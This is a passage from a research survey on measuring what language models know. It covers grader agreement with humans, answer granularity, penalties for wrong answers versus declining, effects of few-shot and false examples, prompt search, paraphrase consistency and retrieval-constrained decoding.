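SimpleQA Verified also changed how the grader treats a response that names several candidates. If a response lists Barack Obama's children as either Malia and Sasha or Malia and Jackie, contains-match marks it correct and the original SimpleQA prompt marks it incorrect. SimpleQA Verified marks it not attempted unless the response settles on one pair. The grading prompt in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) marks such answers incorrect.

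Graders still have trouble separating wrong answers from missing ones. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of the test, found that the grader often labelled irrelevant or garbled output "not attempted". On one model's responses, the grader agreed with human experts on this distinction only 75.3 per cent of the time, and a revised prompt raised that to 97.6 per cent. These errors don't affect plain accuracy, since wrong and missing answers both earn zero, but they do affect any score that penalises wrong answers.

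### How well model graders agree with people

More recent model graders agree with people much more closely than GPT-3.5 did. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the options from multiple-choice questions and let models answer freely. A second model then judged whether each response matched the reference answer. The researchers measured how well its judgments agreed with the true verdicts using Scott's π, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

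On mathematics questions, where a rule-based checker determined which answers were correct, a grader with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 when given the reference answer but only 0.72 without it. Access to the reference therefore mattered far more than the grader's size. The original multiple-choice format reached only 0.26, mostly because it gave models credit for picking out answers they could not produce.

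Chandak and colleagues also had people grade free responses to questions from two broader benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The best automatic graders agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Several models changed rank substantially when they were scored on free responses instead of multiple choice. However, the study kept only questions that both annotators judged to be specific and to have a single answer, which removed more than half. It did not test whether a model could fool the grader with vague answers or lists of candidates.

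Other checks give similar results. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compared a Gemini 2.5 Flash grader with two people on 400 short answers. The grader's kappa was 0.97 with one person and 0.93 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.95. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 grade the same 4,160 responses, and the two models agreed on 98.2 per cent. In most of the disagreements, one model had labelled the response partially correct or "other".

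These figures seem to conflict with Feng and colleagues' table, where a model grader rejected about a fifth of the correct answers. This is probably because the human checks differed. The annotators in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* compared each response with the reference answer, as the grader did. If the reference is incomplete or out of date, grader and annotator will both reject a correct answer, and agreement will still be high. Feng and colleagues had their annotators check the facts instead, and estimate that about 30 per cent of the sampled answers that Wang and colleagues had marked incorrect are correct.

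FactForm, their own grader, accepts any response that matches a reference, provided it makes no false statement about what the question asked. Otherwise it usually relies on a short note compiled from Wikipedia using only the question, so the response can't influence which evidence the note includes. FactForm reduced the credit withheld from correct answers from 19.8 to 8.2 per cent, but increased the credit given to wrong answers from 2.7 to 7.3 per cent.

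### How specific an answer has to be

Model graders can also reject answers that are true but less specific than the gold answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, a model grader accepted about 3 per cent of the answers people marked wrong but rejected 15 per cent of those they marked correct. Some of the rejected answers fit the facts but left out detail.

Yona and colleagues gave each question gold answers at several levels of granularity. They started with questions built on Wikidata triples, looked up short descriptions of the people and places involved, and had Google's PaLM 2-L write progressively broader answers. For example, the answers to where Fiona Lewis was born are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. The set has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. In a hand-checked sample of 124 questions, every answer was true, though 6 per cent were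 trivial, meaning that someone could give them without knowing who the question was about.

The scorer finds the most specific level *i* that the response matches, using token F1 with a cut-off. A match at any level counts as accurate. A separate informativeness score gives less credit to broader answers:

$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda (i-1)}$$

If λ is 0.5, Westcliff-on-Sea earns 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37.

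With ordinary greedy decoding, accepting answers at every level of detail raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models tended to give specific answers even when they were wrong. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the economist Mark Bils's date of birth, it gave three different dates, all in the correct year, 1958. They therefore sampled several responses to each question and had a model state what the responses had in common, which in this case was "1958". With these combined answers, accepting every level raised accuracy by nearly 20 points.

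That gain compares two ways of scoring the same combined answers, so it is larger than the improvement over greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, about 50 per cent of PaLM 2-M's answers were correct at some level, with about 45 per cent fully specific and 5 per cent broad. Combining the samples raised the total to about 57 per cent, but the fully specific share fell to about 37 per cent while the broad share rose to 20 per cent. Yona and colleagues also acknowledge that broad answers are easier to guess, since a Russian-sounding name can suggest "Russia" as a birthplace.

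The same question arises when a test asks what a building is made of, the gold answer is "Tuckahoe marble", and the model answers "marble". Exact match and contains-match both score this 0, while F1 scores it 0.67. A SimpleQA-style grader could mark it correct or incorrect, because the grader's prompt requires the important information in the gold answer but allows missing details that the question did not ask for.

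"Marble" is true and answers the question, so a test of whether models give true answers should credit it. But it is weaker evidence that the model has stored the fact in the triple, because marble is a reasonable guess for any grand building. Based on Yona and colleagues' definition of a trivial answer, we can check this by removing the building's name from the question and measuring how often a guess is right. If these guesses do nearly as well, most of the credit for broad answers belongs in *f*. The fairest score would count "marble" as correct about the material and report separately how often the model named the exact stone. Question writers can avoid some of these cases, as Wei and colleagues did by asking "which city" or "what year" instead of "where" or "when".

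### What to do when a model declines

A grader can label every response correctly and still give different scores to two models with equal knowledge. Suppose models A and B each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions and, for each of the other 50, have a best guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right. A declines to answer those 50, while B guesses and gets 15 right and 35 wrong.

| Scoring rule | A declines when unsure | B always guesses |
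|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 50 | 65 |
| SimpleQA F-score (%) | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Total points, wrong answers cost 1/3 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Total points, wrong answers cost 1 | 50 | 30 |
| Total points, wrong answers cost 3 | 50 | −40 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary accuracy encourages models to bluff, because a guess can gain a point and never lose one. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability *q* of being right then gains on average by answering only if

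$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q > t$$

The penalties in the table correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. (Kalai and colleagues' paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) B's guesses are right 30 per cent of the time, so they are worth making only under the lowest threshold.

SimpleQA's F-score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those attempted, as the F1 in the legal study did. With *C* correct, *W* wrong and *D* declined, it equals 2*C*/(2*C* + 2*W* + *D*). Wei and colleagues point out that a model can always raise its expected F-score by guessing when it is more than 50 per cent sure. Guessing also helps at lower confidence, as long as that confidence is above half the current F-score. A model scoring 30 per cent would gain from guesses with only a 16 per cent chance of being right.

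The choice of scoring rule can change how real models rank. In Haas and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5 per cent of the questions and GPT-5 attempted 94.6 per cent. Each was right on about 54 per cent of those it attempted, so their accuracies over all the questions were 19.2 and 50.9 per cent. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, Claude Opus 4 would rank first of the 13 models, although all 13 would score less than the zero a model would get for declining every question. These results do not show that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 had stored the same amount, because Claude Opus 4 may have declined the harder questions. Nobody had told the models about a penalty, and knowing about one might have changed which questions they attempted.

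Penalising wrong answers helps measure whether a model can be trusted, but it can hide stored knowledge. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 60 per cent sure of a correct answer should decline to give it, which lowers *p*. Epoch AI's instruction to guess every time avoids this but raises *f*. Publishing the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers lets readers apply whichever scoring rule suits their purpose.

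Errors in grading can also make a system withhold correct answers. In a pilot, Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose a method for adjusting two models' stated confidence. At a threshold of 80 per cent confidence, the chosen methods let through 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than the unadjusted confidence, and blocked only 8 more wrong ones. Exact match had marked many correct answers wrong, which favoured methods that gave those answers low confidence. A repeat on new questions found a much smaller loss, which could have been due to chance.

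## How prompt wording and examples change the score

Solved examples in the prompt can raise a score in two ways. They can show the form an answer should take, which raises *c*, or help the model retrieve a fact it has stored, which raises *p*. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) uses them only for the first purpose, placing two before each closed-book question to get short, comparable answers. Either effect raises exact match. Contains-match ignores extra words, so comparing the two scores roughly indicates which effect is at work.

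### What a single example does

*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced FACT-Bench, a set of 20,000 questions about facts that models have very probably seen. Each question comes from a Wikidata triple whose object also appears in the Wikipedia article about its subject. The questions cover 134 relations, and the answers are names, dates or numbers. Half the questions are about the most-viewed quarter of subjects and half are about the least-viewed quarter. A language model wrote the questions, and like SimpleQA's, they name the kind of answer wanted.

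The main results come from 2,000 questions that the researchers checked by hand, replacing 201 that were ambiguous or that Wikipedia did not support. They tested 31 models, all from 2023 or earlier, with the same examples and the same instruction to answer as concisely as possible. Six of the models show the main patterns:

| Model | Exact match, 0 / 1 / 10 examples (%) | Contains-match, 0 / 1 / 10 examples (%) |
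|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B (base) | 3.45 / 28.85 / 30.45 | 30.35 / 29.85 / 31.55 |
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 14.65 / 33.25 / 35.05 | 35.20 / 34.15 / 36.75 |
| Vicuna-7B (instruction-tuned) | 24.65 / 31.15 / 31.00 | 33.25 / 33.80 / 34.65 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 28.45 / 38.90 / 40.75 | 29.25 / 39.80 / 42.60 |
| LLaMA-65B (base) | 35.25 / 47.15 / 52.45 | 49.20 / 48.45 / 54.10 |
| GPT-4 (instruction-tuned) | 58.60 / 59.85 / 65.90 | 64.65 / 63.20 / 69.15 |

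Adding one example to the prompt raised MPT-7B's exact-match score from 3.45 to 28.85 per cent, while its contains-match score fell by half a point. Without the example, the model produced the right names about as often, but inside longer text. Of the answers that passed contains-match, 11 per cent also passed exact match without the example and 97 per cent with it. Examples also raised InstructGPT's score, mostly by changing the form of its answers.

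With Mistral-7B, by contrast, the two scorers differed by less than a point without an example, so its answers were already short. One example raised both scores by more than 10 points, so it must have changed what the model answered. The scores alone don't show whether the example improved recall or stopped the model from responding with something other than an answer, as base models may do when given a bare question.

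Further examples raised scores less. When Yuan and colleagues tried every number from zero to ten on the LLaMA models, scores levelled off after three to five. GPT-4 was an exception, gaining another 2.7 points on contains-match between six and ten examples. Even a gain on contains-match can partly reflect the form of the answers, because that score depends on how a model writes dates, and one of the ten examples showed the expected date format.

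Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, separated the two effects more directly, though on an older kind of model. They gave BERT-large the fill-in-the-blank facts from LAMA, with and without ten completed sentences about other subjects. The examples raised accuracy from 30.36 to 36.23 per cent. They then compared how BERT ranked the right answer among candidates of the same type, such as other cities. With examples, this rank rose for 33 per cent of the facts, fell for 31 per cent and stayed the same for the rest, which is close to what chance would produce. The examples had helped BERT give the right type of answer, but had barely helped it choose the right one within that type.

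The type of answer can be hard to infer from a template alone. LAMA's template for citizenship is "[subject] is [blank] citizen", so a model may answer "Danish" when the gold answer is "Denmark". Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy on that relation by 43 points.

### Base models against their instruction-tuned versions

Leaving examples out of the prompt can reverse a comparison between models, since examples mainly help models that don't already know what form to use. Vicuna-7B is LLaMA-7B with further training on conversations. Without examples, Vicuna scored 10 points higher than LLaMA on exact match (24.65 per cent against 14.65) but 2 points lower on contains-match (33.25 against 35.20). With ten examples, it scored 4 points lower on exact match as well (31.00 against 35.05).

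Yuan and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning harms recall, and for this pair it probably does, but only slightly. With ten examples, the gap on contains-match is 2.1 points, so about half of the exact-match gap comes from extra words in Vicuna's answers. On the full evaluation set of 15,000 questions, where chance matters less, LLaMA-7B leads on contains-match by 1.6 points without examples and 1.8 points with ten.

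The gap varies across other pairs. With ten examples, Mistral-7B led its instruction-tuned version by almost 12 points on contains-match, while Falcon-40B led its own by only 2. Contains-match does not make up for a lack of examples. With none, Falcon-40B scored 30.90 per cent on it, more than 9 points below its instruction-tuned version. All the models received the same plain prompt, which may have put some of the instruction-tuned ones at a disadvantage if their later training used a chat format.

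Training can improve the form of a model's answers even as fewer of them contain the right one. In a separate experiment, LLaMA-7B was trained on 5,000 FACT-Bench questions. Its exact-match score with no examples in the prompt rose from 14.65 to 28.75 per cent, but its contains-match score fell from 35.20 to 29.85 per cent. Some of that drop may be because its longer answers before training sometimes included the right answer by chance.

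The choice of training questions also mattered. LLaMA-7B scored 33.85 per cent on contains-match after training on questions it could already answer, and 28.75 per cent after training on the same number of questions it had got wrong. Both sets used the same answer form, so the 5-point difference is more likely to come from recall.

### Examples with false answers

False answers in the examples can lower a large model's score, so the examples do more than show the form of an answer. Yuan and colleagues replaced the answer in each of the ten examples with a random one from the same relation. For instance, the answer to "In which military branch did Henry Curtis serve?" changed from "Royal Navy" to "United States Marine Corps". LLaMA-65B's exact-match score fell from 52.45 to 29.45 per cent, and Falcon-180B's from 53.45 to 37.05. Smaller models were almost unaffected.

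The researchers suspected that the large models did worse because they knew the example answers were false. For each model they therefore made two sets of examples, one from questions it had answered correctly and one from questions it had got wrong, and shuffled the answers in both. Exact-match scores were as follows:

| Model | Number of false examples | Model knew the true answers (%) | Model did not know them (%) |
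|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 10 | 26.60 | 42.90 |
| LLaMA-33B | 10 | 42.20 | 46.25 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32 | 24.45 | 40.80 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 10 | 41.60 | 41.30 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 32 | 29.95 | 40.55 |

A model that has stored the true answers can detect that the false ones are all plausible, of the right type and wrong, and it may continue that pattern. The ten examples look like ordinary questions and answers to a model that hasn't stored the true answers. LLaMA-7B, the smallest model tested, was unaffected by either set. When the example answers were true, it made little difference whether a model had already stored them.

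This result is the clearest evidence that examples can affect recall as well as form. The weights were the same in every run, so *s* was too. The false answers had the same form as the true ones, so *c* should have changed little. LLaMA-65B lost about half its score because *p* fell: it stopped giving answers it could otherwise give. A tester who copies a few faulty gold answers into a prompt could cause a milder version of this problem.

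*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and better-known paper, seems to contradict this. It tested 12 models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. The form of the examples mattered more. When the labels were random English words instead of real options, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label directly. When the labels were removed, models did about as well as with no examples, or worse.

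Several differences between the tasks could explain the contrast. In classification, even randomly chosen labels show the model which labels exist, which may be most of what it needs. Factual questions have no such short list of possible answers. Random labels are also often right (about half the time when there are only two), whereas nearly all the shuffled answers in FACT-Bench were wrong. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, one model, GPT-J, performed nearly 10 per cent worse on classification. Model size probably matters too. Apart from GPT-3, their models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and ten false examples also had little effect on models of that size in FACT-Bench. Min and colleagues did not test open-ended answers, but guessed that correct examples might be unnecessary for those too. The FACT-Bench results suggest that this guess is wrong for large models.

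### Searching for a better question

The wording of the question can matter as much as the examples. Petroni and colleagues had written one template for each relation in LAMA. Jiang, Xu and colleagues looked for better ones in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), arguing that a model may have learned a fact from sentences quite unlike the tester's template. They made new templates from the words that linked the subject and object of known facts in Wikipedia sentences. They also paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. They then used a separate set of Wikidata facts to find which templates worked best.

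BERT's top prediction for "DirectX is developed by [blank]" was Intel, but for "[blank] released the DirectX" it was Microsoft, which is correct. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a template about sports positions raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 points. For religion, "[subject] who converted to [blank]" scored 60 points higher than "[subject] is affiliated with the [blank] religion".

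Across all 41 relations, the best single templates raised BERT-base's score from 31.1 to 34.1 per cent, and a weighted combination of templates raised it to 39.6. The score was 52.6 per cent when a fact counted as known if any template produced it. Jiang and colleagues describe each improvement as a tighter lower bound on what the model knows.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

That description is correct only if a better template does no more than help the model retrieve facts. A template chosen for its accuracy may instead lead the model to guess the test's most common answers, which raises *f*.

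Some of the highest-scoring templates look suspicious. For the relation between people and the cities where they worked, Cao and colleagues found that "[subject] was born in [blank]" scored 40.25 per cent and "[subject] used to work in [blank]" scored 11.01. The first is a worse way to ask where someone worked, but its typical answers are closer to the typical answers in the test. Cao and colleagues also gave BERT the templates with the subjects hidden. In more than half of the relations, the answers it favoured correlated at above 0.6 with those it gave when the subjects were included. On a new dataset in which every object of a relation occurred equally often, accuracy with LAMA's own templates was 16.47 per cent instead of 30.36.

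Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, took prompt search further with OptiPrompt and then tested it for this fault. OptiPrompt replaces the words of a template with lists of numbers and adjusts them to maximise the model's correct answers on a training set. It raised BERT-base to 48.6 per cent on LAMA. But it also got some facts right on a network with random weights, which had no stored facts to retrieve. A simple word-counting classifier, trained on the same data without any language model, got 24.6 per cent. It had learned, for example, that any organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

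They therefore divided LAMA into "easy" facts, which systems like these could predict from the training data alone, and "hard" facts, which they could not:

| Source of the prompts | Easy facts (%) | Hard facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten (LAMA) | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues, best single templates | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt (automatic word search) | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

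AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the handwritten templates on easy facts and only 2.4 on hard ones. One of its prompts, for positions people had held, produced "bishop" for every person in the test. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on hard facts is better evidence of improved recall, though Zhong and colleagues warn that some hard facts may also be predictable in ways their classifiers missed. BERT may also have stored some of the easy facts, so the split between easy and hard facts can't give an exact value for *f*.

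Jiang and colleagues knew of this problem and also report an average that gives every distinct answer equal weight. The baseline that always chooses the most common answer scores 2.2 per cent on this measure, compared with 22.0 per cent on the ordinary one. The combined templates improved BERT-base by 8.5 points on the ordinary measure but by only 3.8 on this one, from 22.8 to 26.6. A large part of the 8.5-point gain therefore came from common answers.

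One way to reduce the risk is to choose a prompt without looking at the gold answers. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, chose the template with the highest mutual information between the questions *X* and the model's answers *Y*:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The first term is high when the model's answers vary across the whole set of questions, and the second is low when the model is confident about each one. A prompt that produces "bishop" for everybody scores low on the first term. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method closed on average 90 per cent of the gap in accuracy between a typical template and the best of 20. But none of the eight datasets was a closed-book test of triples. The closest was a set of multiple-choice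 questions about common sense, so the method's value for factual recall is uncertain.

### A list of facts with no question

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, removed the question altogether. They objected that prompt search can favor wording that gives away information. For example, in Jiang and colleagues' study, "[subject] is elected [blank]" scored higher than "[subject] has the position of [blank]", but "elected" rules out jobs such as professor.

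To test whether a model knows that Einstein was born in 1879, they take other people's names and birth years and write them in a row, separated only by spaces: "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The model has to infer from the pairs that a birth year comes next. The real test uses 50 pairs. The researchers then take the correct object and 99 others from the same relation, and calculate the probability that the model would write each one after the list. The model counts as knowing the fact if the correct object has the highest probability of the 100:

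$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \,\in\, \{y^*\} \cup \mathcal{Y}} P(y \mid x_1\, y_1 \dots x_{50}\, y_{50}\; x)$$

Here $x$ is the subject, $y^*$ is the correct object, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of 99 alternatives and the numbered pairs are the examples. A random choice would be right 1 per cent of the time. The calculation compares a fixed list of strings, so the length and style of a model's usual answers don't affect the result.

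When Wu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the sentence "Peter Grünberg was born in" after two similar sentences about other laureates, it continued with the correct year, 1939, even if the years in the examples were wrong. When the prompt was only a list of names and years, the model wrote 2007 after one example pair and 1939 after four, but it wrote 2007 again when the years in the four pairs were wrong. The sentence already contained the question, so its examples only had to show the form of the answer, whereas the pairs in the list also had to convey the question.

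Longer lists were fairly robust to obscure examples. When 40 of 200 pairs were invented people with invented birth years, Mistral-7B's probabilities for the birth years of the real laureates around them hardly changed, but they fell sharply when the 40 were real laureates with false birth years. This matches the FACT-Bench finding that false examples do the most harm when the model knows the truth.

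Wu and colleagues compared the list with templates from Jiang and colleagues' collection, using four open models and 12 relations:

| Method | Correct object appears in the generated text (%) | Correct object is most probable of 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| List of 50 pairs | 61 | 78 |
| Handwritten templates | 45 | 71 |
| Templates mined from text | 32 | 50 |

The list's lead over handwritten templates shrinks from 16 points to 7 when the model only has to rank the options, so more than half of the lead probably came from getting the answer into the expected form. The comparison also favours the list because the templates were chosen at random and included no examples. For one relation, the original broadcaster of a television programme, the researchers put a template's words between each subject and object and kept the same number of examples. The bare list did as well as these versions or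 somewhat better. The benefit seems to come mainly from having many examples, and the wording of the question adds little once they are present.

Using the list, the researchers tested 49 open models on 20,000 facts from 50 relations. Llama-2 scored 74.1 per cent with 7 billion parameters and 84.6 per cent with 70 billion, but the larger version was right about only 80 per cent of the facts that the smaller one got right. Almost all chat versions scored lower than their base models. As with FACT-Bench, the extra training may have removed some facts or merely made the models worse at continuing a bare list.

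The scores probably include a good deal of guessing. Pythia's smallest version, with only 70 million parameters, ranked the right object first among 100 for 33.4 per cent of the facts, and it seems unlikely that so small a model had stored a third of them. The list removes the hints in a question's wording, but a model can still infer from the 50 sample answers which answers are common, and a subject's name can reveal its object, as "BMW E9" reveals the manufacturer. A control that hides the subject, like Cao and colleagues', would give some idea of how much of the score to assign to *f*.

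The method also needs at least 50 other facts with the same relation, and its ranking version needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't release. Wu and colleagues question what a correct answer means. A model might continue "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" without connecting the relation to the word "capital", and it needs that connection to help a user who asks for the capital of Germany.

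### The same question in different words

If a single wording can miss a stored fact, a tester can try several and check whether the answers agree. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote and checked 328 templates for 38 relations. For example, "*Homeland* premiered on" and "*Homeland* originally aired on" are both completed by a television network. They let models choose only from objects that occur with the relation, which makes the task easier. For the 31 relations that allow only one correct answer, they compared each model's choices for every pair of templates. The seven BERT-like models gave the same answer to both templates between 50 and 61 per cent of the time.

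BERT-large was the most consistent, and its accuracy depended heavily on how many wordings it had to get right:

| Requirement for counting a fact as known | BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct with at least one wording | 65.7 |
| Correct with the original LAMA wording | 48.1 |
| Correct with every wording | 29.5 |

The first figure is too lenient because a relation had almost nine templates on average, and each gave BERT another chance to guess from a limited set of answers. The last is too strict because one awkward template can make BERT miss a fact that it retrieves with the others. Consistency alone is weak evidence of knowledge, since a system that always gives the most common object for a relation is perfectly consistent but was right 23.1 per cent of the time.

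Newer models are still inconsistent on individual questions, though their average scores are fairly stable. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest from 2025, on paraphrased questions from SimpleQA and three other benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that were too similar to the original or had changed its meaning. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 question pairs and agreed that 92 to 98 per cent, depending on the dataset, had exactly the same meaning. The models answered without random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the wording.

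GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 per cent on the original SimpleQA questions and an average of 37.4 per cent across all the wordings, but averages can hide changes in both directions. SimpleQA labels each response as correct, wrong or no answer. For GPT-3.5, the label for the original question differed from the most common label across its paraphrases on 21.8 per cent of the questions. The model was correct on only 9.1 per cent of the original questions and 6.8 per cent by majority label, so at most 15.9 points of the 21.8 can involve a correct answer. The rest must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer, which don't affect accuracy.

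Faghih and colleagues take a correct answer to any one wording of a question as a sign that the model knows the answer but fails to retrieve it reliably. In support, they found that having a model paraphrase the question for itself recovered some of the missing answers. As with BERT, though, more wordings also give a model more chances to guess correctly.

Some of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from faulty scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared rule-based answer extraction with a model grader across different prompts. For Gemma-2.0, an open Google model, accuracy had a deviation of 0.28 between prompts under the rules and 0.005 under the grader. Average accuracy was also higher under the grader, because the rules rejected valid answers when a prompt changed their form. Those swings therefore came mostly from *c*. Careful rules written for a particular benchmark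 gave results almost as stable as the grader's.

That finding is compatible with the one from SimpleQA, because many individual answers can change while the average stays stable. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on average, models gave two or more different answers to 15 to 30 per cent of benchmark questions when the wording changed. With a good grader, one sensible prompt may be enough to estimate a model's average score, but the model's answer to one wording of a question is weak evidence about whether it has stored that particular fact.

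## What happens when the answer must be one short name

Solved examples only suggest how long an answer should be. Many tests also enforce a length or form through an instruction, a token limit or a list of permitted names. These rules make answers easier to score but also affect which facts a model gets credit for.

### Rules that limit the answer

LAMA had the strictest rule, limiting each answer to one token. As *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out, "New York City" cannot be an answer in such a test. The rule also ties the questions to one model's vocabulary, because models split words into tokens differently. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) dropped about 15 per cent of LAMA so that every answer was in the vocabulary of RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. It warned against comparing RoBERTa's scores directly with BERT's, because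 the two models had answered slightly different sets of questions.

Models that write freely don't need a one-token limit, so testers now usually ask for a short answer in the prompt instead. Calderon and colleagues tell the model to respond "only with the answer to the question". *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) uses a stricter prompt that allows only the name of a person, place or object and forbids full sentences and explanations. These instructions mostly affect *c*, the share of correct answers that the scorer credits, and they matter less when the grader accepts different wordings, as Calderon and colleagues' does. They can also lower *p*, the share of stored facts that the model produces, because they stop the model from writing out its reasoning first.

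A hard cap on answer length is riskier. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* allowed each model five tokens per answer. For each model and dataset, it kept 1,000 questions that the model had answered with an exact match, so its sample of "known" facts excludes answers longer than five tokens. It then asked the same questions at higher *temperatures*, which make improbable tokens more likely, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the gold answer. Some of the smaller models lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy. Part of that loss may come from the cap, since an answer that begins "I think it was probably" uses all five tokens before it gets to a name.

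Many tests are also designed as if each question had one right answer, but questions about facts taken from a database often have more. Almost a third of the 19,137 questions in YAGO-QA, which El Hamdani and colleagues built for their 2025 paper, have more than one gold answer.

### Choosing from a list of permitted names

Retrieval-Constrained Decoding is a form of *constrained decoding*, which lets a model write only strings from a fixed list. The model's weights stay the same. If the list contains only standard names, such as "Paris Saint-Germain" but not "PSG", exact match won't reject a correct answer for using a variant of the name.

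The method starts by collecting candidate answers. For a question about who owns a metro station, it takes every owner recorded under the database's "owned by" relation, whatever they own. Each candidate has only one name, based on the title of its Wikipedia article. The list always contains the gold answers because they come from the same database.

The names then go into a *prefix tree*, in which names that start with the same tokens share a branch. "Paris FC" and "Paris Saint-Germain" would run together through "Paris" and then divide. At each step, the program finds which tokens can continue a path through the tree and rules out all the others. As *Constrained Decoding* (2026) explains, the remaining probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. If $A_t$ is the set of permitted tokens at step $t$, the new probability of a permitted token is

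$$p_C(w_t \mid w_{<t}) = \frac{p(w_t \mid w_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in A_t} p(v \mid w_{<t})}$$

and every other token has a probability of zero.

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as its first token, "Florence" 0.2 and "Rome" 0.1. If we permit only the two cities, the probability of "Florence" rises to 0.67 and that of "Rome" to 0.33. The model then answers "Florence" instead of starting a sentence. Florence still ranks above Rome, so at this step the constraint only removes the extra words.

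The constraint can have a larger effect at later steps. If a model starts to write "San Francisco", but "San Marino" is the only name on the list that begins with "San", the model has to write "San Marino" even if it originally gave that answer almost no probability.

When the model reaches the end of a name, it can either stop or write a separator and start another name. The program splits the output at the separators and treats the result as a set, so the order of the names doesn't matter. With $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of generated names and $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of gold answers, precision and recall are

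$$P = \frac{|\mathcal{G} \cap \mathcal{T}|}{|\mathcal{G}|}, \qquad R = \frac{|\mathcal{G} \cap \mathcal{T}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

and F1 is again their harmonic mean. In one example, the gold answers for Lionel Messi's teams are Argentina, Barcelona, Inter Miami and Paris Saint-Germain. The output has the three clubs right but gives Spain instead of Argentina. Precision and recall are both 3/4, so F1 is 0.75, whereas comparing the whole answer with the whole gold list would give 0. The final score averages over relations, which stops a few easy ones from dominating.

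El Hamdani and colleagues tested 11 open models on two datasets. YAGO-QA covers 50 relations from YAGO, a cleaned-up version of Wikidata whose rules remove about 28 per cent of Wikidata's triples. Its questions involve only people, places and things with a Wikipedia page, so the models are more likely to have seen them in training. KAMEL has 12,200 questions on 122 relations, many of them specialised, such as a singer's voice type or a person's cause of death. The prompt included solved examples for the same relation and told the model to give only the answer, both with and without the constraint.

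The constraint raised every model's score on both datasets. Llama-3.1-70B went from 32.3 to 46.0 per cent on YAGO-QA and from 8.7 to 32.0 on KAMEL. With the constraint, Llama-3.1-8B reached 33.0 on YAGO-QA, slightly above the 70B model's score without it. The 70B model was still 13 points ahead when both were constrained, so this does not mean that the two models know about the same amount.

On KAMEL, the unconstrained test hid such a difference. Both Llama models scored 8.7 without the constraint, but with it the larger one scored 32.0 and the smaller one 17.6. The larger model is from the same family and has almost nine times as many parameters, so it very likely stored more of these facts.

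### Knowledge or a hint

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that models contain much more knowledge than ordinary decoding shows. In one experiment that helps test this conclusion, they replaced the separate list for each relation with a single list of 3,643,601 entities. It contains every YAGO entity that has a Wikipedia page and is the object of at least one relation in the test.

| Permitted answers on YAGO-QA | Llama-3.1-70B, F1 (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, F1 (%) |
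|---|---|---|
| Anything | 32.3 | 20.8 |
| Any of 3,643,601 entities | 35.8 | 29.1 |
| Only objects of the relation in the question | 46.0 | 33.0 |

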